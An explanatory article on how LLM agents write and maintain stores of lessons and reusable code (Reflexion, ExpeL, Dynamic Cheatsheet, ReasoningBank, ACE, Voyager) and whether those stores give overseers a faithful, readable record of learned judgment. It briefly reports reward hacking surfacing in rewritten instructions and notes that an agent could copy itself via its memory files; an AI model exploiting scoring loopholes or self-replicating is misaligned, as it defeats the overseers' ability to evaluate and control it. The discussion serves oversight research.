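# Reflection notes and lesson libraries in LLM agents as readable records of learned judgment

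## What is a written store of lessons, and when does it record judgment?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. It acts on an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository, observes the result and chooses its next action. After an attempt, some agents also write notes on what went wrong or what worked, and they read some of those notes before a later attempt. An early example is *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, whose agents write a short critique of a failed attempt and keep it for the next try. Anyone can read the notes because they are in ordinary language. Whether they are a record of what the agent has learned depends on how the store of notes works and on what one expects of a record.

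### How a frozen model can improve

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In the agents discussed here, the weights do not change after training. While the agent works, the model has access only to its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The window holds the task description and the trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning and actions. When the attempt ends, the window empties and the weights are unchanged. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant with this limitation. Every Monday it works out the layout of the codebase again, then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

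An attempt usually yields some feedback, which at its simplest is a pass or a fail. For programming tasks, feedback can come from unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output on chosen inputs. Shinn and colleagues had their agents write such tests for themselves. A second language model can also judge the attempt. Designers can also write rules by hand. One of Shinn and colleagues' rules flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. Businesses also produce feedback unintentionally. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists whether a customer accepted the proposed solution and whether a worker had to edit the agent's draft before sending it. Most of these signals show that an attempt failed but give very little information about why.

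A model with fixed weights can still do better next time if its input changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, have a formula for this, which in words comes to:

y = policy(task, retrieved raw experience, retrieved condensed experience)

Here y is the agent's output and the policy is the frozen model. Raw experience is the stored trajectories, unedited, and condensed experience is the lessons or summaries the agent distils from them. Some systems supply both, others only one. Since the policy stays constant, a lasting change in how the agent handles a given task must come from the retrieved text, provided nobody has altered the surrounding software. A single better attempt is weaker evidence of such a change, because models generate text partly at random and a second try can succeed by luck.

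Zhao and colleagues define raw experience as traces of successful trajectories, whereas condensed experience also draws on failures. In a system built that way, the only record of a failed attempt is what the agent wrote about it, which makes lessons from failures harder to check.

### The cycle, followed through one example

Suppose a research agent is training a small neural network on a fixed budget. The network is a separate model, and the agent's own weights don't change. The agent picks a learning rate of 0.001, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The error falls for 400 steps, then shoots up and never comes back down. The run has diverged, and the agent has wasted a fifth of its budget.

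The agent now *writes* a lesson. It has the trajectory and a verdict of failure, and it must decide which of its many choices to blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The agent writes, "Runs at a learning rate of 0.001 diverge. Start at 0.0003, and if the error climbs, lower the rate before changing anything else."

A person or a program then has to maintain the store. A week later the agent may write a second lesson, that a learning rate of 0.001 works well if the rate rises gradually over the first few hundred steps. The two lessons appear to conflict. The system can keep both, merge them or delete one, though a crude design can only add new entries.

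Later the agent gets a new task, to train a larger network on different data, and the system must *retrieve* the relevant entries. This step can fail without an obvious error. Du points out that the agent's immediate input often makes a poor search query. The new task description may well not mention learning rates or divergence, so a search for similar text misses the one entry that would help. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe some systems that search the store once, at the start of a task, and others that search it again as the work proceeds.

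If the search succeeds, the lesson enters the context window next to the task, and the agent can use it. The agent then starts at 0.0003, and the run finishes.

Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the upper line, the action a at step t depends on the current input x, on what the reading operation R returns from the memory M, and on the agent's goals g. In the lower line, an update operation U turns the old memory into the new one, given the input, the action, the observed result o and any reward r. U covers both writing and maintenance. Stored text shapes the agent's actions, which in turn determine what there is to store. Du concludes that one bad entry can spoil the store for many later steps. The example has a less obvious form of this problem. Once the agent starts every run at 0.0003, it stops producing evidence about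 0.001, so a mistaken lesson can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Judgment as distinct from stored facts

Much of what agents store is not judgment. "The training data is in the second folder" is a fact about the environment, and "the user wants dates with the day first" is a fact about a person. Hu and colleagues distinguish this factual memory from experiential memory, which holds what the agent has learned from its own successes and failures in order to solve problems better. Judgment here means deciding what to try, abandon or distrust, and it belongs in experiential memory. The learning-rate lesson contains both fact and judgment. Its opening sentence is, or purports to be, a fact about certain runs. The instruction to lower the rate before changing anything else is judgment, because it ranks one response to trouble above all the others.

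In research, this kind of judgment is more familiar as "research taste", which Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, defines as judging which experiments are worth running before their results are known. Companies do not appear to have handed this judgment over to agents. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents left to choose for themselves committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, even though the researchers had required a minimum period of exploration.

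Judgment about failure is perhaps the hardest kind to write down. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that a negative result may mean that the method is flawed, that the evaluation was set up wrongly, or that the result is a real and interesting finding. The diverged run is similarly ambiguous, since the learning rate may have been too high, a corrupted batch of data may have arrived at step 400, or the network may have an instability worth studying. The same paper holds that no amount of prompt engineering can replace the domain knowledge needed to decide between such readings. That is a strong claim, and designers of lesson stores in effect assume otherwise, since a retrieved lesson is more text in the prompt. They have some reason to, because human researchers also learned when to distrust a result partly from failed runs.

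The natural place to look for judgment in a store is its condensed lessons, because they state principles outright, though they are also the part furthest from the evidence. Raw trajectories show judgment in action, such as when the agent drops one approach for another, but the reader has to work out the principle.

### Why an overseer would want it in text

An overseer who wants to know what an agent has learned to distrust can read the agent's file if it learned by writing lessons down. If it learned by changing its weights, the answer is spread across numbers that nobody can read directly. Hu and colleagues argue that people can inspect memory stored as text, correct it, move it to another system, and trace a decision back to particular entries. Memory in weights is implicit, but they consider it better suited to broad patterns that apply across many situations.

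Text is also easier to undo than a weight update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* raises the concern that a model which keeps updating its weights in use is, at month six, no longer the model that anyone evaluated. If the problem is in a retrieved document, someone can delete the document. Text is also more practical because each weight update requires training infrastructure, risks erasing older abilities and, as *Learning on the Job* notes, needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks.

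Biddulph and Carroll apply the same reasoning to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. Their method improves a model by rewriting its instructions rather than changing its weights, so any strategy it finds must appear in the instructions. They found that these instructions described the exploits quite openly, which lets an overseer delete the offending lines.

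Safety researchers have made this preference a design goal. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours agents that store memories in natural language, reason visibly when they use them and write new ones through explicit commands, with people free to edit anything. It also separates four respects in which a memory system can be more or less legible. Writing the learning-rate lesson in plain English makes only its *storage* legible. Its *retrieval* may not be legible if the system picks entries by comparing long lists of numbers and nobody can tell why it chose one entry over another. *Modularity* is whether people can detach the memory from the model, which is easy with a text file. *Usage* is whether the agent mentions the lesson in its reasoning or just behaves differently after reading it.

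Storing lessons as text has limits. Some learning may not fit into notes, and Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, try to determine which adaptations need new weights. Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, which favors text overall, concedes that an agent whose acquired character is stored in a few files could reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights.

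The more serious problem is that the argument assumes the entries influenced the decisions traced back to them. It also assumes that someone can tell which lessons are false and need correcting.

### Five things a good record would need

People who call a store of lessons "what the agent has learned" may be making several claims at once. The table separates five of them.

| Property | What it means for the learning-rate lesson | How one could check |
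|---|---|---|
| Truth | The high learning rate really was what made the run diverge | Repeat the failed run and change one suspect at a time |
| Causing the improvement | Later runs go better because the agent had the store | Give the same tasks and the same budget to an agent without it |
| Acting on the content | The agent picks 0.0003 because the lesson contains that number | Change the number and see whether the choice changes |
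| Completeness | The agent learned nothing else of consequence from the run that is missing from the store | Compare the store with the full trajectory |
| Readability | A person can find the lesson and understand it | Hand a person the store and ask what the agent will do next |

Zhao and colleagues call acting on the content "experience faithfulness", the degree to which changing the stored experience changes what the agent does. Du uses "faithfulness" to mean whether recalled information is accurate and current, which is listed as truth in the table. The shared word makes it easy to miss that an agent can closely follow inaccurate notes.

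The real cause of the diverged run might have been a corrupted batch of data. In that case, the batch made training diverge at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.0003 training continues despite it. The lesson is then false as a diagnosis, yet following it helps the agent's runs finish more often, and every score the developers track goes up. Meanwhile, the bad data remains, every later run trains more slowly than it needs to, and an overseer who reads the store comes away with a wrong belief about why things improved.

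Now suppose the lesson is true, and the agent retrieves it, starts at 0.0003 and succeeds. The agent might have started at 0.0003 anyway, because its training had already given it a sensible default and the first run was an unlucky exception. In that case the lesson is accurate and the agent's behaviour matches it, but the store contributed nothing. The trajectory alone can't show whether this happened, so one has to see what the agent does without the note.

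A store can help an agent even if the agent doesn't use its content. For example, any block of text under a heading about past experience might make the agent proceed more carefully. Removing the store would then hurt performance, but changing 0.0003 to 0.03 in the lesson would make no difference. Zhao and colleagues report results of this kind for one of the systems they tested. An agent can also use the content and do worse as a result. It might follow the lesson exactly on the larger network, train too slowly and run out of budget.

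A store can meet the other conditions and still be incomplete. Suppose that after the divergence the agent also tried gradient clipping, a standard remedy that caps the size of each adjustment, and it didn't help. The agent wrote only about the learning rate, and the system discarded the trajectory. With no record of the failure, the agent tries clipping again a month later. Even diligent note-taking would leave a gap, because much of an agent's judgment came from training and was in the weights before it wrote its first lesson. A preference for small learning rates might have come from training, for example. At best, the store is a complete record of what the agent has learned from its attempts, so an overseer can't rely on it for a full account of the agent's judgment.

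People can see at a glance that a stored lesson is readable, and this tends to make them trust the rest of its qualities. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes this limit in a design that stores routines as plain-language procedures. The format allows people to audit what the agent keeps, but it does not test whether a routine works beyond the tasks that produced it. The learning-rate lesson is short and clear, and it would be just as clear if the data had been corrupt. A store can also become harder to read as it grows. Two sentences about learning rates are easy to take in, but four thousand clearly written entries are not, especially when some contradict each other and most were written for tasks that nobody remembers.

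## How do agents turn past attempts into written lessons?

After the diverged training run, the agent had to decide what lesson to write, where to store it, and what to do with its existing lessons. Five designs from 2023 to 2025 differ in how they handle these decisions, and most of them address a weakness in an earlier design.

### Notes for another try at the same task

Reflexion, the oldest of the five, divides the work among three components. The *actor* attempts the task. The *evaluator* scores the trajectory, often with no more than a pass or a fail. After a failure, the *self-reflection model* reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, then writes a short paragraph about what to do differently. The actor starts the same task again with this paragraph in its context window, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The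 memory changes as follows:

noteₜ = Reflect(trajectoryₜ, scoreₜ, memoryₜ)

memoryₜ₊₁ = the newest Ω notes among memoryₜ and noteₜ

Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the maximum number of notes in memory, between one and three so that the notes would fit in the context windows of the time. When the memory is full, a new note replaces the oldest one. Nothing merges or corrects the notes.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands in a simulated home. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1 next to a lamp, and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked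 up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

According to the note, the attempt failed because of the order of the search, but the agent also took the mug first in the successful attempt. The note probably helped because it gave the lamp's location. That location applies to only one room, and Reflexion uses it only there, because its notes are for further attempts at the same task.

Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, where the agent solved 91.0% in 2023, against 80.1% for GPT-4 on its own. For each problem, the model wrote up to six unit tests, ran its code against them and reflected when a test failed. GPT-4 had only one try per problem, so the 11-point gap combines the effects of the notes and the extra tries, which later researchers set out to separate.

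On MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, at 77.1% against 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced this to the tests the agent writes to check its own code. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When wrong code passes, the agent submits it without writing a note, so its memory has no record of the failure.

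They also tested the system with and without some of its parts on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full system solved 68%, or four more problems. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, apparently because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept editing it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that written reflection helps only when the agent has evidence that its code failed.

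The ALFWorld comparison is fairer because the baseline could also retry. The agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the agent with notes finished 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four attempts without improvement.

### Rules that carry over to other tasks

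Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *ExpeL* to produce lessons that would help an agent with tasks it had never seen. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying its failures with Reflexion, and the system keeps every trajectory. A language model then writes general rules from these trajectories. Sometimes it compares a failure and a success at the same task, which makes credit assignment easier because anything the agent did differently when it succeeded may be the cause. At other times it looks for habits shared by a group of successes at different tasks.

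The model sees the current list of rules each time and can make up to four changes to it:

- ADD puts in a new rule with an importance count of 2.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by 1.
- UPVOTE expresses agreement with a rule and raises its count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE expresses disagreement and lowers the count by 1.

The system deletes a rule when its count reaches zero, so it takes two consecutive votes against a new rule to remove it. Suppose the list contains a rule to start training at a learning rate of 0.0003, and the model then reads a successful run in which the rate rose gradually to 0.001. The model could edit the rule to include this exception, which would also raise the rule's count.

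The counts only record how often a model marked agreement with each rule while reading trajectories. They don't measure how well the rules work, because the system never tests a rule by running the agent with and without it.

Once training ends, the list stops changing. The agent gets one attempt at each new task, with the whole list in its prompt alongside a few successful trajectories from similar tasks. One ALFWorld rule advised the agent to consider what an item is and how it is typically used when searching for it. An agent without the rules looked for a pan in drawers and cabinets, while the agent with them went to the stove burners. That rule is much closer to judgment than a record of a lamp's location, and it would apply in any kitchen.

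On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several searches in Wikipedia, the success rate rose from 28% to 39%. On ALFWorld it rose from 40% to 59%. The rules account for only part of these gains, because the agent also had the retrieved trajectories. With rules alone, it scored 36% on HotpotQA and 50% on ALFWorld. With trajectories alone, it scored 31% and 55%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that general guidelines suit analyzing search results, while household tasks depend on exact sequences of actions that the agent can copy from an example.

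GPT-4 wrote the rules, but the agent ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so some of the gain could have come from GPT-4's general knowledge. When GPT-3.5 wrote the rules instead, the HotpotQA score was only 32%. But general knowledge can't explain the whole gain, because rules drawn from the few worked examples in the prompt, without any of the agent's own trajectories, were no better than having no rules.

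Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the rule-writing model the agent's reflections along with its trajectories. The agent's score on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%. An agent with no rules scored 28%, and one with rules the researchers wrote by hand after carefully studying the agent's mistakes scored 32%. The researchers suspect that some reflections contained invented claims that misled the model. This is only one benchmark, but it is a reason to draw lessons from trajectories rather than reflections.

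The rules also helped on FEVER, a set of fact-checking tasks. GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA list using a few examples of the new task, and accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Both benchmarks use the same Wikipedia search tool, so this was a transfer between fairly similar tasks.

### One document, rewritten after every question

ExpeL learns in a training phase and then stops. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had a model go on learning while it answered a stream of test questions, with nobody telling it which answers were right. Its store is a single document of strategies and pieces of code. A *generator* answers each question with the document in view, and then a *curator*, which was the same model with a different prompt, rewrites the document:

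answerᵢ = Generate(questionᵢ, documentᵢ)

documentᵢ₊₁ = Curate(documentᵢ, questionᵢ, answerᵢ)

The curator has to judge for itself whether the answer is correct and worth generalising. It can also remove or improve entries it considers wrong or outdated, and it is instructed to keep the document compact.

In this cumulative version, the document changes only after the model has answered, and earlier answers are gone unless the curator put them in. A second version uses retrieval and reverses the order. It looks up the three most similar earlier questions together with the model's answers, revises the document with these in view, and only then answers the new question:

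similarᵢ = Retrieve(questionᵢ, earlier questions and answers)

documentᵢ = Curate(documentᵢ₋₁, questionᵢ, similarᵢ)

answerᵢ = Generate(questionᵢ, documentᵢ)

The earlier answers carry no mark of whether they were right, so a mistake can come back as an example.

The most striking result is on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For instance, 7, 7, 8 and 11 give 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles. With the retrieval version, it wrote a short Python program early in the sequence to search through possible expressions, the curator saved the approach, and accuracy reached 99%. With the same detailed instructions but an empty document, it solved 19%, so better instructions explain only a small part of the gain.

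This case is about as favourable to a lesson store as any could be, because all 100 puzzles have the same form and one program solves them. The valuable entry was also code, which Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, had already made the basis of its memory. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and a curator can save only what the generator produces, so the model's score on the same puzzles rose only from 12% to 14%.

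Claude's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, rose from 23% to 50%, or about eight more correct answers out of 30. Suzgun and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little. These models produced few correct solutions, filled the document with flawed strategies and were then bad at repairing it.

### How rewriting loses lessons

In the cumulative version, the curator rewrites the whole document after every question, so an entry survives only if the curator copies it each time. If each rewrite kept 99% of the entries, about 37% of the original ones would be left after 100 rewrites.

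The loss can also be sudden. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and other uses. They tracked the document's length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Point in the run | Length of document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
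| No stored document | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In a single rewrite, the curator cut the document from 18,282 tokens to 122. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse* and attribute it to models' tendency to compress a long text when they have to write it out in full. The long version had improved accuracy by only three points over having no document, while the short one left the agent 6.6 points worse off than with none. The reason isn't clear, but the agent may have followed a few general remarks instead of its own sensible defaults. This is one case study, by researchers who were proposing an alternative, but the risk exists in any design that lets a model regenerate its whole store. Unless someone kept the older versions, an overseer also loses most of the written evidence of 60 steps of learning.

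A related problem is *brevity bias*, the tendency of systems that improve prompts to settle on short, generic instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from Gao and colleagues' work on prompts for generating software tests. Repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same sentence, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which left out the details that make a test useful. For the diverged training run, the equivalent would be to replace the lesson about 0.001 and 0.0003 with "choose the learning rate carefully". That advice is true, but it wouldn't help an agent much, and an overseer couldn't check it against a failed run.

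Context collapse destroys detail already in the store, whereas brevity bias can keep detail from being recorded in the first place. However, Zhang and colleagues accept that brief, high-level instructions often work better than long ones on HotpotQA, and that a single rule may be enough for the Game of 24. They argue for detailed lessons when agents use complicated tools or when tasks depend on specialist knowledge.

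### Adding entries and leaving the old ones alone

The simplest protection against rewriting is never to touch an old entry. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, chose this approach, mainly to keep the rest of their system easy to study. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. After every task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The same model then writes up to three entries. If the verdict was success, its instructions are to explain why the attempt worked, and if it was failure, to draw a lesson that would prevent a repeat. The system adds the results to the end of the store:

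verdictₜ = Judge(taskₜ, trajectoryₜ)

storeₜ₊₁ = storeₜ + Extract(trajectoryₜ, verdictₜ)

For a new task, the system by default finds the most similar past task and puts only that task's entries in the prompt. It also prompts the agent to discuss, at each step, whether to use each entry. This should make it easier to see which lessons the agent uses, though the agent may not always do what it says. The store keeps the original trajectory of each attempt, failed or successful, next to the entries it gave rise to, so a person who doubts a lesson can go back to the attempt behind it.

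Ouyang and colleagues describe one strategy, "User-Specific Information Navigation", as a single item that evolves over a run. At first it is a procedure for finding the right links on a page. Later versions advise the agent to recheck identifiers, then to use search and filters so that it doesn't miss anything, and finally to compare the results with the task's requirements. But the system only adds entries, so the earlier versions presumably remain in the store, and the agent could still retrieve them.

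Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved its success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much lessons from failures contribute. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, so failures added 3.2 of the 10.7 points gained. Agent Workflow Memory, an older design that stores successful routines, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when it received failures too. Failed attempts seem to be worth storing only if they are turned into lessons about what to avoid.

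In a version that uses more compute, the agent makes five attempts at each task and the model compares them before writing its entries, much like how ExpeL pairs failures with successes. This raised the Gemini 2.5 Flash score on WebArena to 51.8%.

ReasoningBank cannot suffer a context collapse, but it also can't correct anything. If an early lesson is wrong, it stays, along with every near-duplicate, and researchers have since looked at whether such stores decline over long runs. The system that Zhang and colleagues propose, ACE (short for agentic context engineering), also adds entries one at a time but does some maintenance. It has three roles. The *generator* attempts the task and points out which stored entries it found useful or misleading. The *reflector* works out what went wrong or right, over several rounds if necessary, and can label each entry the generator used as helpful, harmful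 or neutral. The *curator* writes new entries, and ordinary software merges them into the store, which Zhang and colleagues call a playbook:

playbookₜ₊₁ = Merge(playbookₜ, Curate(playbookₜ, Reflect(trajectoryₜ, feedbackₜ)))

Every entry is a separate bullet point with an identifier, counts of how often it was helpful and harmful, and the text of the lesson. In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues' prompts for AppWorld, the agent has to add up the money sent to roommates. It guesses who the roommates are from words such as "rent" in payment descriptions and gets 79 instead of the correct total, 1,068. The reflector finds that the agent relied on an indirect clue although the phone app lists the roommates as contacts. The curator then adds a rule to identify people from the correct app and never from payment descriptions. This rule is specific enough for an agent to follow and for a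 person to check.

The curator receives the whole playbook, but its prompt only lets it add bullets, not rewrite existing ones, so a careless response can at worst add a bad bullet. This is how ACE prevents context collapse. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on AppWorld by running ACE with and without these incremental updates. On the easier of AppWorld's two sets of test tasks, the agent completed 63.7% with no playbook, 67.3% with a playbook but no incremental updates, and 76.2% with both. Incremental updates therefore accounted for 8.9 points of the 12.5-point gain.

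Itemised entries also weaken brevity bias, because ten specific lessons don't have to be merged into one general sentence. The playbook can hold tens of thousands of tokens, and the agent decides while working which parts are relevant. Some of the bias remains, though. The curator is still instructed to be concise and told that a focused playbook "is better than an exhaustive one", which fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' own argument that playbooks should be comprehensive. On AppWorld, the agent read more than twice as many tokens per task with a playbook as without one, though most of this text is the same every time and providers charge less for repeated text.

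Merging can still lose information. The software compares the meaning of bullets numerically and removes those that are too similar. For example, it might classify the two lessons about a learning rate of 0.001 as duplicates and delete the exception for a rate that rises gradually. The software also prunes older or less useful bullets when the playbook exceeds a set length.

ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it built its playbook from training tasks with known solutions. When the systems learned during the run without seeing solutions, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis. All three of ACE's roles used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so no stronger model could add its own knowledge to the lessons, as GPT-4 may have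 done in ExpeL. ACE also raised the newer GPT-5.1's score on the easier AppWorld tasks from 54.2% to 65.8%.

### How good the feedback has to be

On AppWorld, ACE lost only about two points when the reflector couldn't see the correct solutions, because the agent's code either runs or produces an error, which is informative in itself. FiNER, a benchmark for labelling items in financial documents, gives no such signal. The model scored 70.7% there without a playbook, and ACE raised this to 78.3% when correct answers were available during training. When the systems had to learn during the test without correct answers, both ACE (67.3%) and Dynamic Cheatsheet (68.3%) scored lower than the model with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without reliable feedback, misleading entries can pollute the store.

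Moderately bad feedback seems to do little damage to scores, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's judge was right about the outcomes of the shopping tasks 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed. Zhang and colleagues had a reflector write deliberately harmful advice during training on FiNER. Accuracy was still 76.1%, well above the baseline, when the reflector did this at every fifth step. It fell below that of the model without a playbook only when the reflector did this at every step.

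Both teams present this as robustness, which it is for someone who wants a capable agent, but it is less welcome to someone who wants to read the store as a record. A judge that is right 70% of the time mislabels three attempts in ten, and the system then prompts the model to explain why a failed attempt succeeded or why a successful one failed. Many of the resulting lessons could be false even if the agent performs about as well as it would with a better judge, just as a wrong diagnosis of the diverged run could still help later runs.

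### The five designs compared

| Design | Unit stored | Who writes it | Feedback it needs | How entries change or disappear | Do lessons cross tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | A paragraph about one failed attempt | A self-reflection model | A pass or fail from the environment, self-written tests, fixed rules or a model | New notes push out the oldest, with a limit of one to three | No, they serve only retries of the same task |
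| ExpeL | A general rule with an importance count, alongside successful trajectories | A model that compares trajectories, GPT-4 in the main tests | Success or failure on training tasks | The model edits rules and votes on them; a rule goes when its count reaches zero | Yes, and to a related benchmark after adaptation |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | One document of strategies and code | A curator, the same model that answers | None from outside, since the curator judges the answers | The curator rewrites the whole document for every question | Yes, within a stream of questions |
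| ReasoningBank | A titled piece of advice, stored with its trajectory | The agent's own model | A model's verdict of success or failure | They never do | Yes, through a search for similar past tasks |
| ACE | A bullet point with counts of helpful and harmful uses | A reflector finds the lesson and a curator words it | Results of running code, or correct answers | Software updates the counts, merges near-duplicates and prunes long playbooks | Yes, through a shared playbook |

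## How do agents store experience as reusable code?

The agents described so far keep mostly advice, which a model has to read and apply again on every task. An agent can also save the program that solved a task and rerun it. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into better tools. The agent stored what it learned in a library of programs and a list of the tasks it had completed or failed, without changing the weights of its underlying model, GPT-4.

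### Voyager's library of programs

Minecraft has no set goal, so the agent needs a way to choose its tasks. GPT-4 proposes them one at a time, a process that Wang and colleagues call the *automatic curriculum*. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to seek as many diverse discoveries as possible and avoid tasks that are still too hard. It also describes the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures. An agent in a desert, for instance, should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

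GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, with instructions to keep it generic because later functions will build on it. Software runs the function in the game, and GPT-4 receives three kinds of feedback. The game may report that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. The code interpreter reports errors. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and had to change it to a wooden axe. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic, which reads the agent's state, judges whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests what to do. GPT-4 revises the function and tries again. If it is still stuck after four rounds, the agent requests a different task.

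A program enters the library only when the critic accepts the result:

libraryₜ₊₁ = libraryₜ + (descriptionₜ, programₜ), if the critic confirms that task t is complete

GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes the description, and the system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. The system combines this with feedback from the game and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best. It adds them to GPT-4's prompt so that the new function can call them. For example, a function that crafts an iron pickaxe could call earlier functions for mining and smelting iron, and a later function could call the pickaxe function.

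Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues ran it without the library, it reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but it took 29 rounds to reach iron tools instead of 21. It never reached diamond tools, which the full system did in one run out of three. Without the library, its discoveries also tended to level off late in a run, which makes sense if the library matters most once tasks depend on earlier ones.

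They then put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It completed all 12 attempts with the library and 11 without it. The library mainly saved time, for instance by cutting the rounds needed to make a compass from 26 to 18. The researchers also gave the library to another agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all 12 attempts without it and completed four with it. These are small samples from a 2023 model, but they were early evidence that one agent could use what another had stored.

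Removing the critic reduced the number of items discovered by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. However, the critic also determines when the agent moves on to another task, so this result doesn't show how much unchecked programs would harm the library. The critic also sometimes failed to recognise that having spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider. Such mistakes keep working programs out of the library.

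### What a program leaves out

Suppose the research agent from the earlier example saves a training function with the learning rate set to 0.0003. An overseer can run it and see whether the network trains. The overseer can also easily check the trajectory to see whether the agent called the function, whereas it is harder to tell whether a lesson in the prompt affected anything. But the function doesn't show that an earlier run at 0.001 diverged, or that a corrupted batch of data might have been the real cause.

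A function stored without a diagnosis can't contain a false one, but the overseer learns only what the agent does and very little about why. A model can give the reason in a comment, as programmers normally do, but running the code doesn't test the comment, and the function works equally well if the stated reason is wrong.

Code is especially poor at recording when *not* to use it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as four components:

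S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the applicability condition, which determines whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. The policy π is the procedure, T determines when it has finished, and R is the interface, which gives the skill's name, its inputs and what it returns. An ordinary function has a procedure and an interface and finishes when it returns, but it usually has no explicit applicability condition. Voyager's search for similar descriptions is a rough substitute, since it finds programs that sound relevant without checking whether they suit the situation.

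Unlike ReasoningBank's store, Voyager's library leaves out most failures, because Voyager adds a program only after the critic confirms that it succeeded. Failed tasks stay on a list passed to the curriculum, but without an explanation of what went wrong.

### Text and code from the same experience

*Metis* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Wuhan University, compares text and code memory. The researchers gave the same agent the same experiences on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, stored once in each form. They classify a memory by how the agent uses it. Text memory is material that the agent reads and reasons about, even if it contains code, while code memory consists of tools that the agent calls.

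Building the code took about 2.5 times as many turns and roughly a million more tokens, because a model had to explore the apps, write each tool and debug it. Once built, the code took less work to use, since a single call replaced several steps of reasoning.

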